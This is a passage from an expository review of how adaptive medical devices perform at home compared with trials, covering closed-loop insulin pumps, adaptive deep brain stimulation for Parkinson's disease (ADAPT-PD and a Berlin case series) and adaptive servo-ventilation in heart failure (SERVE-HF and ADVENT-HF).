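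Researchers would learn more by starting with a list of everyone who received a pump and accounting for each of them, as Lal and colleagues tried to do at Stanford. Public health systems are well placed to do this. England's National Health Service piloted hybrid closed-loop systems in its clinics, and *Long-term assessment of the NHS hybrid closed-loop real-world study* (Ng, Wright and colleagues, 2024) assessed children and young people twelve months after they started, using HbA1c as well as time in range. HbA1c is useful here because it is a blood test and does not depend on what people upload.

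*Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control*, a small study of Omnipod 5, reports on 100 people with type 1 diabetes, 87 of whom had data on their pump use at twelve months. The median user in that group spent 98% of the time in automatic mode. Even if the other 13 had all given up, the dropout rate would be 13%, well under half of Stanford's figure for the 670G. For survivor bias to explain the difference, it would have to come from another source, such as how the 100 people were chosen.

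This also suggests that Omnipod 5's low time in range in the meta-analysis has a different cause from the 670G's problems. People in the clinic study kept the system in automatic mode, so the cause may be the mix of users rather than disuse. Nallicheri and colleagues note that Americans can get Omnipod 5 through a pharmacy and pay as they go, while other pumps usually come with a four-year contract. That makes it easier to try, and may attract people who would never have joined a trial or committed to a conventional pump. The meta-analysis included at most three studies of the system, so its estimate may also change with more data.

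### Fewer tasks for the user

If the better match is at least partly real, the most likely reason is that the newer pumps leave less for the user to do. Da Silva and colleagues describe two changes in the 780G's algorithm. Medtronic relaxed the conditions that make the pump leave automatic mode, and exits fell to 0.9 a week among home users, compared with 5.8 in the children's trial of the 670G. The pump can also give correction boluses by itself as often as every five minutes, whereas the 670G could only recommend them. These automatic corrections made up 14% of all insulin. They partly make up for a forgotten or underestimated meal, a lapse that used to end in an alarm.

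The third change was to the sensor. Control-IQ worked from the start with a sensor that needs no calibration, and Medtronic later introduced one for the 780G. *Glycemic Outcomes During Early Use of the MiniMed™ 780G Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop* compared 176 people who had come from the pivotal trial with about 36,000 home users, all using the new sensor. Both groups spent over 90% of the time in automatic mode, left it about once every ten days and did roughly one finger-prick test a day. The home users included 10,204 people aged 15 or under, the age group in which use of the 670G had declined. The home users had also chosen to upload their data, so their figure for time in automatic mode is biased upward, but the 670G did not reach 90% with children even in its own trial.

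The randomized FLAIR trial, which Nallicheri and colleagues summarize, isolated the algorithm's effect by keeping the pump and sensor the same throughout. In random order, 113 people aged 14 to 29 used the 670G's algorithm for three months and the 780G's for another three. Time in range rose from 57% to 63% with the old algorithm and to 67% with the new one. *New closed-loop insulin systems* adds that the new algorithm set off fewer alerts. The new software therefore raised time in range by 4 percentage points over the old among the young people who had found the 670G hardest to live with. FLAIR could not show whether they would also keep the pump longer at home.

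Over the same years, clinics learned how to train people, parents regained the ability to follow a child's glucose on their phones, and many buyers of the 780G had used an earlier pump and knew what to expect. These changes would also narrow the gap between trial and home, and the published data cannot separate their effects from those of the redesign. But the redesign better explains why support seems to matter less now. Much of the help that trial staff and parents gave 670G users was getting them to calibrate, answer alarms and correct high glucose. Such help matters much less on a pump that needs no calibration, seldom sounds an alarm and makes its own corrections.

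Meals are the main task still left to the user, which may be why younger users had worse results on every system Pöhlmann and colleagues studied.

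## Brain stimulators that respond to brain signals in Parkinson's disease

People with an implanted brain stimulator have even less to do than users of the newest insulin pumps, since they don't have to announce meals or replace sensors. In the main home trial, the adaptive mode ran more than 97% of the time, so disuse, which explained much of the trouble with the 670G, matters little here. Clinic staff do most of the work. They have to choose the signal levels at which the current should change, and those levels are hard to get right in a doctor's office.

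In Parkinson's disease, the brain loses cells that make dopamine, and movement becomes slow, stiff and often shaky. Each dose of the drug levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, helps for a few hours. As the disease advances, patients alternate between "on" time, when the drug is working, and "off" time, when it has worn off. Many also develop dyskinesia, involuntary writhing or jerking that tends to appear when drug levels peak.

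For deep brain stimulation, surgeons place thin wires in one of two small brain areas that help control movement, the subthalamic nucleus or the globus pallidus, and connect them to a battery-powered stimulator under the skin. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of devices implanted so far, for all conditions, at 300,000 or more. Ordinary stimulation delivers the same current all day. That can be too much just after a dose of levodopa, causing involuntary movements (dyskinesia), and too little when the dose wears off. Adaptive stimulation is meant to adjust the current to match these changes.

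### From a brain rhythm to a current

The wires can stimulate the brain and also record the small voltage shifts that nerve cells near the tip produce. In Parkinson's disease, many of these cells fall into a shared rhythm of about 13 to 30 cycles per second (Hz), called the beta rhythm. According to *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation*, a strong beta rhythm accompanies slowness and stiffness, and it weakens when medication or stimulation takes effect.

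Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* that beta explains only 17 to 20% of the differences in severity between patients and has little to do with tremor. However, a controller only has to follow changes in beta within one patient, and those may match changes in severity more closely.

Medtronic's Percept stimulator measures the strength of the rhythm in a narrow band around the patient's own peak, which can lie anywhere from 8 to 30 Hz. It then applies one of two rules, which Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, describe in detail. In single-threshold mode, the current jumps to an upper limit within 250 milliseconds when beta rises above the threshold, and drops to a lower limit just as fast when beta falls below it. The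 purpose is to cut short long bursts of beta. Dual-threshold mode works over minutes, to keep pace with the medication:

reading above the upper threshold: raise the current (over about 2.5 minutes)

reading between the thresholds: hold the current

reading below the lower threshold: reduce the current (over about 5 minutes)

Both algorithms are locked, but a clinician sets the thresholds and current limits for each patient, and these settings greatly change how the algorithm behaves.

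Adaptive stimulation saved less energy at home than in the laboratory, and the lower limit on the current helps explain why. In some early experiments the current could fall to zero, and short studies found that adaptive stimulation used roughly 48 to 74% less energy than ordinary stimulation. But in at least one of them, symptoms sometimes came back. The designers of the home trial therefore set the lower limit at a current that still controlled each patient's symptoms. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), the energy saving in that trial was only 13 to 15%. In single-threshold mode, typical battery life fell by 4% a year, partly because sampling the signal so often uses power.

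### The ADAPT-PD trial

ADAPT-PD, the trial behind the FDA's approval of adaptive stimulation in February 2025, ran at ten centers in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and France. Its main group had 68 patients. (Another 17, whose wires could steer the current in one direction, formed a separate group.) All of them already had a stimulator, responded well to ordinary stimulation, and were stable on their settings and medication. The trial therefore provides no direct evidence about people who start with adaptive stimulation, or about those whose ordinary settings never worked well, who might have the most to gain.

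After about a month of measurements on ordinary stimulation, patients had up to two months of setup, then spent 30 days at home in each adaptive mode that suited them. Those who could use both modes got them in random order and did not know which was which, but everyone knew when the stimulation was adaptive.

The trial excluded people with two stimulators, a pacemaker, a drug pump or marked depression, and those who could not operate the controller even with a caregiver's help. Of the 68 who enrolled, 15 left before setup began. Stanslaski and colleagues report that 11 of those 15 failed the screening for a brain signal. Six had recordings spoiled by artifacts (voltages that do not come from brain cells), four had a rhythm that was too weak or outside the band, and one left before anyone recorded a signal. Some doctors had checked for a signal before enrolling their patients, so the share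 of all patients without one may be higher. But most participants had older wires that were not designed for sensing, which may have made failures more common.

One more patient left before setup. The other 52 went through it as follows:

| | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Began setup | 52 | 52 |
| Left for practical reasons | 3 | 3 |
| Clinicians could not set up the mode | 6 | 3 |
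| Found the mode less effective or hard to tolerate | 8 | 6 |
| Went on to the home comparison | 35 | 40 |

*Patients in the main group of ADAPT-PD, from the FDA's summary.*

During the setup weeks, 39 of 70 patients across both groups (56%) had side effects from the stimulation, most often dyskinesia or worse Parkinson's symptoms, compared with 17 of 60 (28%) during the home comparison. Setup thus worked like a run-in period, since by the time the comparison began, clinicians had fixed many of the problems and the patients least suited to each mode had stopped using it. A good clinic would also fix problems and take patients off a mode that made them worse. The results are therefore a fair guide for patients who get through setup, but too optimistic for those deciding whether to try adaptive stimulation.

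### A revised definition of success

Patients kept a diary for at least three days at a time, noting every half hour whether they were "on", "off" or asleep, and whether they had dyskinesia. The trial's main measure was "on" time without troublesome dyskinesia ("good on time"). In the original plan, a patient counted as a success if good on time under adaptive stimulation was no more than one standard deviation below that under ordinary stimulation, and the aim was for at least half of patients to succeed.

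The FDA objected because the standard deviation came from the trial's own data. The more the results varied, the larger the loss that would still count as success, and the planned statistical test could make success too easy to achieve. Medtronic therefore switched to a fixed margin of two hours a day, which 91% of patients met in dual-threshold mode and 79% in single-threshold mode. The new margin was stricter, so the change did not favor the company. But Medtronic made the change after the data were in, and the FDA treated the figures as descriptive rather than as the results of a formal test.

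A loss of two hours is large, given that the FDA regards a change of one hour as clinically significant. Yet a patient who went from 12 good hours to 10.1 would count as a success. The 91% is the share of patients who did not get much worse, so it may include patients who did not benefit.

The success rate also depends on which participants are counted. When the FDA included people who had completed setup but found the mode unacceptable, counting them as failures, the rates fell to 79% and 64%. For single-threshold mode, the lower end of the confidence interval was then 46%, below the trial's target of 50%. Dividing the same successes by all 68 people who enrolled gives about 54% and 41%. These figures understate the algorithm's performance, since some people left because of travel or worries about stopping their medication for tests, but they are closer to the odds for a patient who has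 not yet been screened.

Average results were better than this definition of success would suggest. Good on time rose from 12.3 to 13.6 hours a day in dual-threshold mode, and off time fell by 1.6 hours. In single-threshold mode, good on time rose by only 0.6 hours. Individual results varied widely. Koeglsperger and colleagues count 22 patients who gained good on time in dual-threshold mode and 13 who lost some. In single-threshold mode, 13 gained and 16 lost, so a few large gains must have lifted the average. In a conference abstract, Bronte-Stewart, a Stanford neurologist who presented the results, reports a spread (standard deviation) of 3.0 hours in dual-threshold mode, more than twice the average gain. Some of that spread is noise, because one bad day can make a patient look worse off when each side of the comparison has only a few days of diary entries.

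### Choosing a mode that did worse

Of the 45 patients who completed the home comparison, 44 chose to continue with adaptive stimulation. Patients who returned to ordinary stimulation had to leave the study, which may have led some to stay with adaptive stimulation. But in a questionnaire about dual-threshold mode, 28 of 40 patients also preferred it to their earlier treatment, and only 4 preferred the earlier treatment.

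According to Koeglsperger and colleagues, patients were nearly as likely to choose a mode that did worse on the diary measure as one that did better, and about 45% preferred adaptive stimulation even though they had less good "on" time with it. The reviewers suggest that patients may have valued things the diary misses, such as steadier symptoms, fewer side effects at certain times of day or a greater sense of control.

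Expectation is another possible explanation. ADAPT-PD blinded patients only to which of the two adaptive modes they were getting, so they knew that a new system was adjusting itself to their brains. In the sham-AI experiments described earlier, that kind of belief was enough to raise people's ratings of their own performance. Here it could have affected the diaries, which patients filled in themselves. And because ordinary stimulation always came first, any change over time would look like an effect of the new mode. A trial that compared adaptive and ordinary stimulation in random order, without telling patients which they were getting, could separate these explanations.

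The trial's main report, *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), concludes that adaptive stimulation was tolerable, effective and safe in people who had been stable on ordinary stimulation. The FDA approved it as an optional setting for carefully selected patients, but wrote that the study's limitations "preclude a definitive conclusion" about whether it works better than ordinary stimulation.

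### Eight patients in Berlin

*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) describes setting up the commercial system for eight patients at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The team used dual-threshold mode and did not select patients for particular symptoms or strong signals. Patients had an average of 7.8 programming visits (range 4 to 13) before the settings were satisfactory or they gave up. One patient with mild symptoms decided that the visits were not worth the effort. Another finished programming but went back to ordinary stimulation because of persistent difficulty walking. The other six stayed with adaptive stimulation.

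The team usually recorded beta at home for two weeks under ordinary stimulation, then set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the daytime readings. If nothing else changed, the reading would be above the upper threshold for a quarter of the day and below the lower one for another quarter. One patient had no home recording, so the team used a live recording from the clinic. The resulting thresholds were too high at home, and the current stayed at its lower limit even though the patient still had symptoms that needed more stimulation.

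That is only one patient, but the mistake is easy to understand because a clinic recording covers a short part of one day, while beta changes with movement, sleep and medication. This is distribution shift within a single person. Busch and colleagues now advise against using clinic recordings to set thresholds.

Home recordings helped but did not fully solve the problem. At the first follow-up visit, the current was stuck at one of its limits in 6 of 16 hemispheres (each patient has two). A stuck stimulator delivers a constant current, as a conventional one does, and that current may be wrong. In one patient's right hemisphere, the current stayed at the upper limit for most of the day until the team raised the thresholds from 110 and 270 to 250 and 500. In 3 hemispheres, beta also drifted over several days, so thresholds that had worked earlier in the week stopped working and the team had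 to adjust them repeatedly.

The lower limit on the stimulation current also proved too low for four of the eight patients once a dose of medication had worn off. The team had chosen that limit while patients were on medication.

After all this tuning, patients' average well-being in momentary phone surveys rose from 5.9 under ordinary stimulation to 6.7 under adaptive stimulation, on a nine-point scale. Movement may have improved, but dyskinesia and tremor did not change. The comparison probably favors the adaptive mode, because patients knew which mode they were in and the adaptive surveys began only after the last follow-up visit, which left out the difficult weeks before it. The team had also just changed the ordinary settings in 7 of the 16 hemispheres to make sensing possible, so some patients may have been doing worse than usual during the ordinary-stimulation surveys.

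The treatment needed close attention in both ADAPT-PD and the Berlin series. In ADAPT-PD, 183 visits across both groups included reprogramming for side effects of stimulation. Only 77 of these visits were during setup, and the adjustments continued for months afterwards. Both studies took place at specialist centers, and in Berlin Medtronic's engineers helped with the first sessions. It is unknown how the device would perform in a hospital that could offer only two or three visits.

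### A feedback loop driven by a false signal

Some problems at home can come from the feedback loop itself. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the rate at which the current changes, which matches the trial's typical settings. Suppose the thresholds are 100 and 200 in the device's units and the current can range from 2.0 to 2.5 milliamps (mA). While the reading is above 200, the current rises by 0.1 mA every 30 seconds, and each step weakens the patient's true beta rhythm by 15 units.

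Late in the morning, levodopa is wearing off and beta reaches 210. The loop corrects this in one step by raising the current from 2.0 to 2.1 mA. Beta falls to 195, and the current holds there.

An hour later the patient has taken another dose, true beta is down to 80, and the current is back at 2.0 mA, where it should stay. But the drug has also caused dyskinesia, and the jerking creates an electrical artifact that adds 130 to the signal. The reading is 210 again, so the device raises the current, as it did before. This time, more current makes the dyskinesia worse, and each increase adds another 30 to the artifact.

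| Time (min:sec) | Current (mA) | True beta | Artifact | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 2.0 | 80 | 130 | 210 |
| 0:30 | 2.1 | 65 | 160 | 225 |
| 1:00 | 2.2 | 50 | 190 | 240 |
| 1:30 | 2.3 | 35 | 220 | 255 |
| 2:00 | 2.4 | 20 | 250 | 270 |
| 2:30 | 2.5 | 5 | 280 | 285 |

The true rhythm has almost vanished, but the reading has kept rising. As with the wristband that lengthened its sessions, the rule is unchanged, but the loop now amplifies a deviation that it used to correct. Each step raises the reading by 15 because it adds 30 to the artifact and takes only 15 off the true rhythm. If each step had added only 10 to the artifact, the reading would have fallen to 200 after two steps and the current would have stopped rising.

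A lower cap on the current limits the harm. With an upper limit of 2.2 mA, the current stops rising after one minute, with the artifact at 190 instead of 280. The reading is still too high, so the current stays at 2.2 mA until the movements ease for some other reason. The drawback is that the patient can get no more than 2.2 mA when a dose wears off and beta really is high.

Clinicians can also lengthen the delay, which is how long the reading must stay above the threshold before the current starts to rise. If the jerks come in two-second bursts, every burst raises the current slightly with a delay of 1.2 seconds, but a delay of 3.6 seconds blocks them all. The extra wait makes little difference in a mode that takes minutes to change the current. Blocking the bursts matters because the current falls only half as fast as it rises. Without a delay, false high readings just over a third of the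 time would drive the current upward, even if the reading was below the lower threshold the rest of the time. But a delay of a few seconds won't block an artifact that lasts for minutes, as one from a long walk might.

The Berlin team used both measures. Four of its eight patients had spells of dyskinesia during the adjustment period, although the current appeared to be following beta properly. Busch and colleagues name movement artifacts as a possible cause. In one of the four, a test in the clinic confirmed that the reading rose during walking mainly because of an artifact, and that this false reading raised the current. The team then sensed only on the side less prone to artifacts, lowered the upper current limit and lengthened the delay to 3.6 seconds. This patient needed 13 visits, the most in the series, and stayed with adaptive stimulation. No one recorded the stronger current then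 making the dyskinesia worse, so the full cycle remains a plausible explanation.

ADAPT-PD was poorly suited to reveal this problem because screening had removed the six patients with the worst artifacts. It also excluded people with two stimulators, in whom one device might pick up the other's pulses and respond to them as if they came from the brain. Under the FDA's labeling, doctors should not use adaptive stimulation in these patients. Other patients can stop a runaway loop by pausing the adaptive mode and returning to a fixed current. During setup, 25 people in the trial had the mode paused at least once because of side effects.

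### Daily tests at home and the long term

Unlike ADAPT-PD, some home studies have kept patients from knowing whether their stimulation was adaptive. In a blinded crossover trial that Koeglsperger and colleagues summarize, Oehrn and colleagues controlled the current with a faster rhythm, gamma (about 60 to 90 Hz). Patients spent less time with bothersome movement symptoms on adaptive stimulation than on ordinary stimulation, and their other symptoms did not get worse.

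*At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Cui, Choi and colleagues, 2026) added daily measurements of movement to a blinded test of beta-driven stimulation in one man. He was in his sixties, had used ordinary stimulation for 12 years and took no dopamine medication. He had four weeks of adaptive stimulation on the left side of the brain, which controls the right hand, and then four weeks of ordinary stimulation, without knowing which was which. Each afternoon he pressed two levers alternately for 30 seconds with each hand, as fast and as regularly as he could.

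His right hand scored 81.2 on average with adaptive stimulation and 76.4 with ordinary stimulation. Tremor appeared in 7% of the tests with adaptive stimulation and in 28% with ordinary stimulation. The standard clinical examination, done once after each four-week period, found the two about the same. Daily testing can therefore detect differences that a single clinic visit would miss. The patient's expectations and memory can't explain the differences here, but the order of treatment might. His score was steady in the first month and declined in the second, which could reflect ordinary stimulation or just a worse month.

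The same recordings help explain why thresholds are hard to set in advance. The man's average current was about 7.5% lower with adaptive stimulation than with ordinary stimulation, and his daytime beta was higher. Thresholds taken from weeks of ordinary stimulation, as in Berlin, are based on a beta rhythm that changes once the adaptive mode starts.

None of this shows whether the benefit lasts. ADAPT-PD followed patients for about ten more months in the mode they preferred. Their average score on a quality-of-life index was 0.76 at the start and 0.73 at the last visit, which the FDA did not consider a clinically significant difference. Because Parkinson's gets worse over time, a nearly flat score might mean that the benefit lasted, but no group stayed on ordinary stimulation for comparison. The later figures are also affected by survivor bias, because patients who went back to ordinary stimulation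 left the study.

Ordinary stimulation has a much longer record than adaptive stimulation. HealthDay's *Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation Effective Long Term for Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports on the 137 of 191 patients who completed five years. Their movement score without medication, where lower is better, fell from 42.8 before treatment to 21.1 after one year and was 27.6 after five. The study's abstract, *Five-Year Outcomes from Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus* (2025), suggests that disease progression may explain the partial loss of benefit. Patients on adaptive stimulation will face the same decline, and clinicians will also have to adjust the thresholds over the years, since the beta rhythm and the current a patient needs may both change. The FDA could not identify which patients are likely to benefit from adaptive stimulation, so for now patients can find out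 only by going through setup.

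## Ventilators that adapt to breathing in people with heart failure

Adaptive ventilators corrected breathing during sleep almost completely in people with heart failure, yet a large trial in home use found that more people died with them than without them. The ventilators' readings showed no sign of trouble, whereas patients with a badly set brain stimulator often notice because their symptoms get worse.

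The patients in this section have heart failure with a reduced ejection fraction, which here means that the heart's main chamber pumps out 45% or less of its blood with each beat. Many of them also stop breathing repeatedly in their sleep. In obstructive sleep apnea, the throat closes while the person is still trying to breathe. In central sleep apnea, the brain stops sending the signal to breathe. *Update on the Pathophysiology, Aetiology and Management of Central Sleep Apnoea* (Chandrasekara and Naughton, 2026) estimates that 25 to 40% of these patients have the central kind. Doctors grade both kinds by the number of breathing pauses an hour, counting times when breathing becomes very shallow as well as times when it stops.

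### A second feedback loop around the first

The body regulates breathing mainly by the level of carbon dioxide in the blood. A high level makes a person breathe harder. During sleep, breathing stops if the level falls below a certain threshold, and resumes once carbon dioxide builds up again. In heart failure, the sensors that track carbon dioxide overreact. They also react late, because blood can take nearly 30 seconds to reach them from the lungs instead of about 10 (Huljev Šipoš, Vergles and colleagues, 2026, *The Intersection of Cardiology and Sleep Medicine*). The sleeper therefore keeps breathing hard after carbon dioxide has fallen far enough, and then stops for too long. Typically, 30 to 45 seconds of heavy breathing alternate with a pause of about the same length, a pattern called Cheyne-Stokes respiration. In terms of the wristband example, the loop's multiplier is close to −1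 or beyond it, so each correction overshoots and sets off the next.

Adaptive servo-ventilation puts a second loop around this one. A bedside machine blows air through a mask, measures the flow and compares it with a target based on the sleeper's own recent breathing. It then sets two pressures:

pressure while breathing out = a base level that helps keep the throat open

pressure while breathing in = base level + support

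The ventilator raises its support when breathing falls short of the target and lowers it when breathing recovers. If no breath comes, it delivers one. ResMed, which made the ventilator used in the largest trial, lists the default settings in *SERVE-HF study* as a base pressure of 5 centimeters of water (a unit of pressure) and a support range of 3 to 10.

Suppose a sleeper has recently averaged 8 liters of air a minute and the target is 90% of that, or 7.2 liters. When breathing fades to 4 liters, the machine adds support over the next few breaths, up to a total pressure of 15. When the sleeper is taking in 9 liters, support drops to its minimum of 3, for a total pressure of 8, so the machine still helps push air into someone who is already breathing more than enough. Researchers later considered this minimum a possible cause of what had gone wrong.

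### Encouraging results on the wrong measures

Heart failure patients with central sleep apnea tend to die sooner than those without it, so doctors had reason to hope that correcting the apnea would help. In short trials, adaptive servo-ventilation reduced breathing pauses and improved sleep and heart function, according to the editorial *Treatment of Central Sleep Apnea with Adaptive Servoventilation in Chronic Heart Failure*. Some small studies also suggested better survival (Komajda and Ruschitzka, 2016, *The Year in Cardiology 2015*).

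An earlier trial, CANPAP, had already given a reason for doubt. It tested a simpler machine, which supplies constant pressure, in 258 patients with heart failure and central sleep apnea. The review *Sleep-Disordered Breathing* reports that breathing pauses fell by 21 an hour with the machine and by 2 without it. Ejection fraction rose by 2.2 percentage points with the machine and by 0.4 without it. Patients who used the machine could also walk farther and had lower levels of a stress hormone in their blood. But after more than two years, they were no more likely than the other patients to have survived without a heart transplant.

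Researchers suspected that the treatment had been too weak, because patients on the machine still had an average of 19 pauses an hour, though the results could also have meant that these measures were poor guides to survival. Patients who got below 15 pauses an hour did much better, with events occurring at 37% of the control group's rate, a hazard ratio of 0.37 (Bradley, Logan and colleagues, 2024, *Adaptive servo-ventilation for sleep-disordered breathing in patients with heart failure*). This suggested trying a machine that could remove the pauses altogether.

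However, that comparison was no longer randomized, because it compared only the patients who responded well with the entire control group. People with healthier hearts may be both easier to treat and less likely to die.

### SERVE-HF

SERVE-HF tested the idea properly. Researchers at 91 centers randomly assigned 666 patients to adaptive servo-ventilation on top of standard heart failure treatment and 659 to standard treatment alone. Staff adjusted the machine in the hospital, and patients then took it home with advice to use it for at least five hours every night. They returned after two weeks, at 3 and 12 months, and once a year after that. That is far less supervision than families had in the first insulin pump trials, and use was modest. It averaged 3.4 hours a day at one year, according to Jaffuel, Philippe and colleagues (2019), in *What is the remaining status of adaptive servo-ventilation?*

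The average number of breathing pauses fell from 31.2 an hour at the start to 6.6 after a year, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The main outcome was the first occurrence of death, a lifesaving procedure such as a heart transplant, or an unplanned hospital stay for worsening heart failure. According to the trial's main report, *Adaptive Servo-Ventilation for Central Sleep Apnea in Systolic Heart Failure* (2015), 54.1% of the ventilator group and 50.8% of the control group had such an event. The hazard ratio was 1.13, with a confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.31, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

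Over an average of 31 months, however, 34.8% of the ventilator group died, compared with 29.3% of the control group, a hazard ratio of 1.28 (1.06 to 1.55). That is roughly one extra death for every 18 people assigned to the ventilator. For deaths from heart and circulatory disease, the ratio was 1.34 (1.09 to 1.65). Much of the difference in deaths did not show up in the combined outcome because it counted only each person's first event, and hospital stays for heart failure were about equally common in both groups.

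The difference in deaths was fairly strong statistically, although deaths alone were a secondary outcome, and researchers who examine many secondary outcomes will sometimes find a difference by chance. ResMed, which helped fund the trial and had good reason to hope the result was due to chance, accepts it as "a true clinical finding". In May 2015, before the paper came out, the company warned doctors not to use the treatment in such patients.

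So the warning came from a randomized trial in home use. The ventilators did at home what they had done in the sleep laboratory, so there was no drop in performance to attribute to an observation effect or distribution shift. The earlier studies failed to predict the harm because they relied on surrogate outcomes and were too small and short to compare deaths. If one of them had followed 100 such patients in each group for six months, at SERVE-HF's death rates six or seven would have died in the control group and about eight in the ventilator group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

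### What might have caused the deaths

A treatment can affect survival through the surrogate or by some other route:

effect on survival = effect of removing the pauses + effect of everything else the machine does

Counting breathing pauses shows that the machine removed them, but not whether removing them helps. The count also leaves out the second term. The proposed explanations differ over which term was harmful.

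Some doctors first suspected that patients who hardly used the machine, or who switched to the other group's treatment (crossover), had distorted the result. This is the weakest explanation, because both problems normally make two groups more alike, which would hide harm rather than create it. ResMed also reports that an analysis of patients by the treatment they actually received showed no sign that either problem had affected the death rate.

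The pressure itself is another possible cause of the deaths in SERVE-HF. Higher pressure in the chest can reduce the flow of blood back to the heart, and a heart that is not already overfilled may then pump less. Jaffuel, Rabec and colleagues (2020), in *Patterns of adaptive servo-ventilation settings in a real-life multicenter study*, regard this effect as clearly demonstrated. But it may not have caused the deaths. In a substudy of 312 patients, the heart's pumping function did not worsen with the ventilator, and ResMed reports that the risk of death was unrelated to how much pressure a patient received.

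The analysis of pressure has two weaknesses. Staff chose the pressure to suit each patient, so patients on high and low pressure also differed in other ways. And with the default settings, everyone received a pressure of at least 8 centimeters of water on each breath in, so comparing 8 with 12 cannot show whether 8 was already too much.

Over-ventilation is a third possibility. A machine that moves too much air removes too much carbon dioxide. The blood becomes more alkaline and its potassium falls, which can disturb the heart's rhythm. This would fit a later analysis, cited by ResMed, in which the extra deaths were sudden, probably due to abnormal heart rhythms, and most common among patients with the weakest hearts.

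Fisser, Gall and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Adaptive Servo-Ventilation on Nocturnal Ventricular Arrhythmia in Heart Failure Patients*, looked for abnormal ventricular rhythms in overnight recordings from 239 SERVE-HF patients. Short runs of rapid beats appeared in 24% of the ventilator group and 18% of the control group, both at the start and after a year. This counts only somewhat against over-ventilation because of survivor bias. Only 141 patients had a usable recording at one year, and anyone who had died suddenly by then was not among them.

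Jaffuel, Rabec and colleagues point out that this explanation remains theoretical, because nobody has measured over-ventilation and its effects on the body together in these patients. They also studied 177 people in France who had used adaptive servo-ventilation for at least a year, most of whom did not have a reduced ejection fraction. Some patients using each of the two main types of algorithm were at risk of over-ventilation.

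Unlike these explanations, which place the harm in the second term, the last one places it in the first. The pauses in breathing may have been protecting the patients. The American College of Cardiology's *Treatment of Central Sleep Apnea in Heart Failure* (2015) lists this and the effect of pressure on the heart as the two mechanisms the SERVE-HF investigators focused on. Chandrasekara and Naughton describe how this protection could work. The deep breaths raise oxygen stores and help the heart eject blood, and the pauses rest the breathing muscles, which then need less of the weak heart's output.

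The most direct measurements come from 20 healthy men breathing thin air equivalent to an altitude of 3,500 meters. Breathing in cycles took 17% less work than regular breathing and supplied as much oxygen. It is unknown whether the same is true in heart failure. In SERVE-HF, among patients who spent at least 20% of the time in Cheyne-Stokes respiration, the ventilator group did worse than the control group on the combined outcome. This would be expected if the breathing pattern protects people, but also if it is a sign of the hearts least able to tolerate the ventilator.

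None of these explanations has been proved. The deaths were sudden and came without a general decline in the heart's pumping, which suggests a disturbed rhythm more than a gradually weakening heart. But over-ventilation, pressure or the loss of a protective pattern could each have disturbed the rhythm.

### ADVENT-HF and the newer algorithm

If the fault lay in the machine's settings or algorithm, a different machine might be safe. ADVENT-HF, which began in 2010, tested one made by Philips. Its algorithm responds to the peak flow of each breath instead of the volume of air breathed per minute, and it automatically adjusts the base pressure to keep the throat open. The default minimum support was zero, so the lowest default pressure during inhalation was 4 centimeters of water, half the level in SERVE-HF.

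The trial enrolled 731 patients at 49 hospitals, 533 with mainly obstructive apnea and 198 with mainly central apnea. Bradley and colleagues found neither harm nor benefit on the main outcome, which combined death, a first hospital stay for heart or circulatory disease and certain heart rhythm problems (hazard ratio 0.95, 0.77 to 1.18). Ventilator users slept more deeply and reported slightly better quality of life. They knew they were being treated, which may have influenced their answers, but overnight recordings confirmed the better sleep.

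For comparison with SERVE-HF, the patients with central apnea matter most:

| | SERVE-HF | ADVENT-HF, central apnea only |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,325 | 198 |
| Algorithm responds to | Air per minute | Peak flow of each breath |
| Base pressure | Fixed | Adjusts automatically |
| Lowest default pressure on breathing in (cm of water) | 8 | 4 |
| Patients with symptoms on light activity or at rest | 76% (in a substudy) | 26% |
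| Pauses per hour on treatment | 6.6 | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Hazard ratio for death from any cause | 1.28 (1.06 to 1.55) | 0.74 (0.44 to 1.23) |

*The figures for symptoms are calculated from patient numbers in Fisser and colleagues and Bradley and colleagues.*

Bradley and colleagues believe that the type of machine best explains why mortality rose in SERVE-HF but not in ADVENT-HF. The default settings differed, and patients with central apnea received about 1.6 centimeters of water less support in ADVENT-HF than in SERVE-HF. But the patients differed too. About three quarters of those in the SERVE-HF substudy had symptoms on light activity or at rest, compared with a quarter in ADVENT-HF. Bradley and colleagues reply that, among their patients with central apnea on the ventilator, those with worse symptoms or weaker hearts did not die more often. That group had only 92 people, so the check could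 easily have missed a real difference.

Chance could also explain much of the difference between the trials' results. Dividing ADVENT-HF's hazard ratio by SERVE-HF's gives 0.58, with a confidence interval from about 0.33 to 1.00, where 1 would mean no difference between the trials. The evidence that the newer machine is safer is therefore borderline, even before considering that the trials enrolled different patients.

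ADVENT-HF tested a different algorithm from SERVE-HF's. Partly because of SERVE-HF, it recruited only 46% of the patients with central apnea that it had planned for, which made it harder to find out whether its algorithm was safe. After ResMed's warning, the organizers paused enrollment and had a safety committee review the data. The committee found no cause for concern, but authorities in Germany and France banned further recruitment of patients with central apnea, and doctors elsewhere referred fewer of them. The pandemic then halted enrollment, and in 2021 Philips recalled its machines because their soundproofing material could disintegrate.

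In *Adaptive servo-ventilation and mortality in patients with systolic heart failure*, Sun, Porter and colleagues (2023) used the records of 90 patients at Ohio State University to compare types of machine in ordinary care. Among people who used their machine for at least three hours a night, 76% were alive after 64 months, compared with 49% of those who used it less. This doesn't show that the machines saved lives. People who keep up a treatment are often healthier or better supported, and the team chose the three-hour cutoff because it gave the largest difference.

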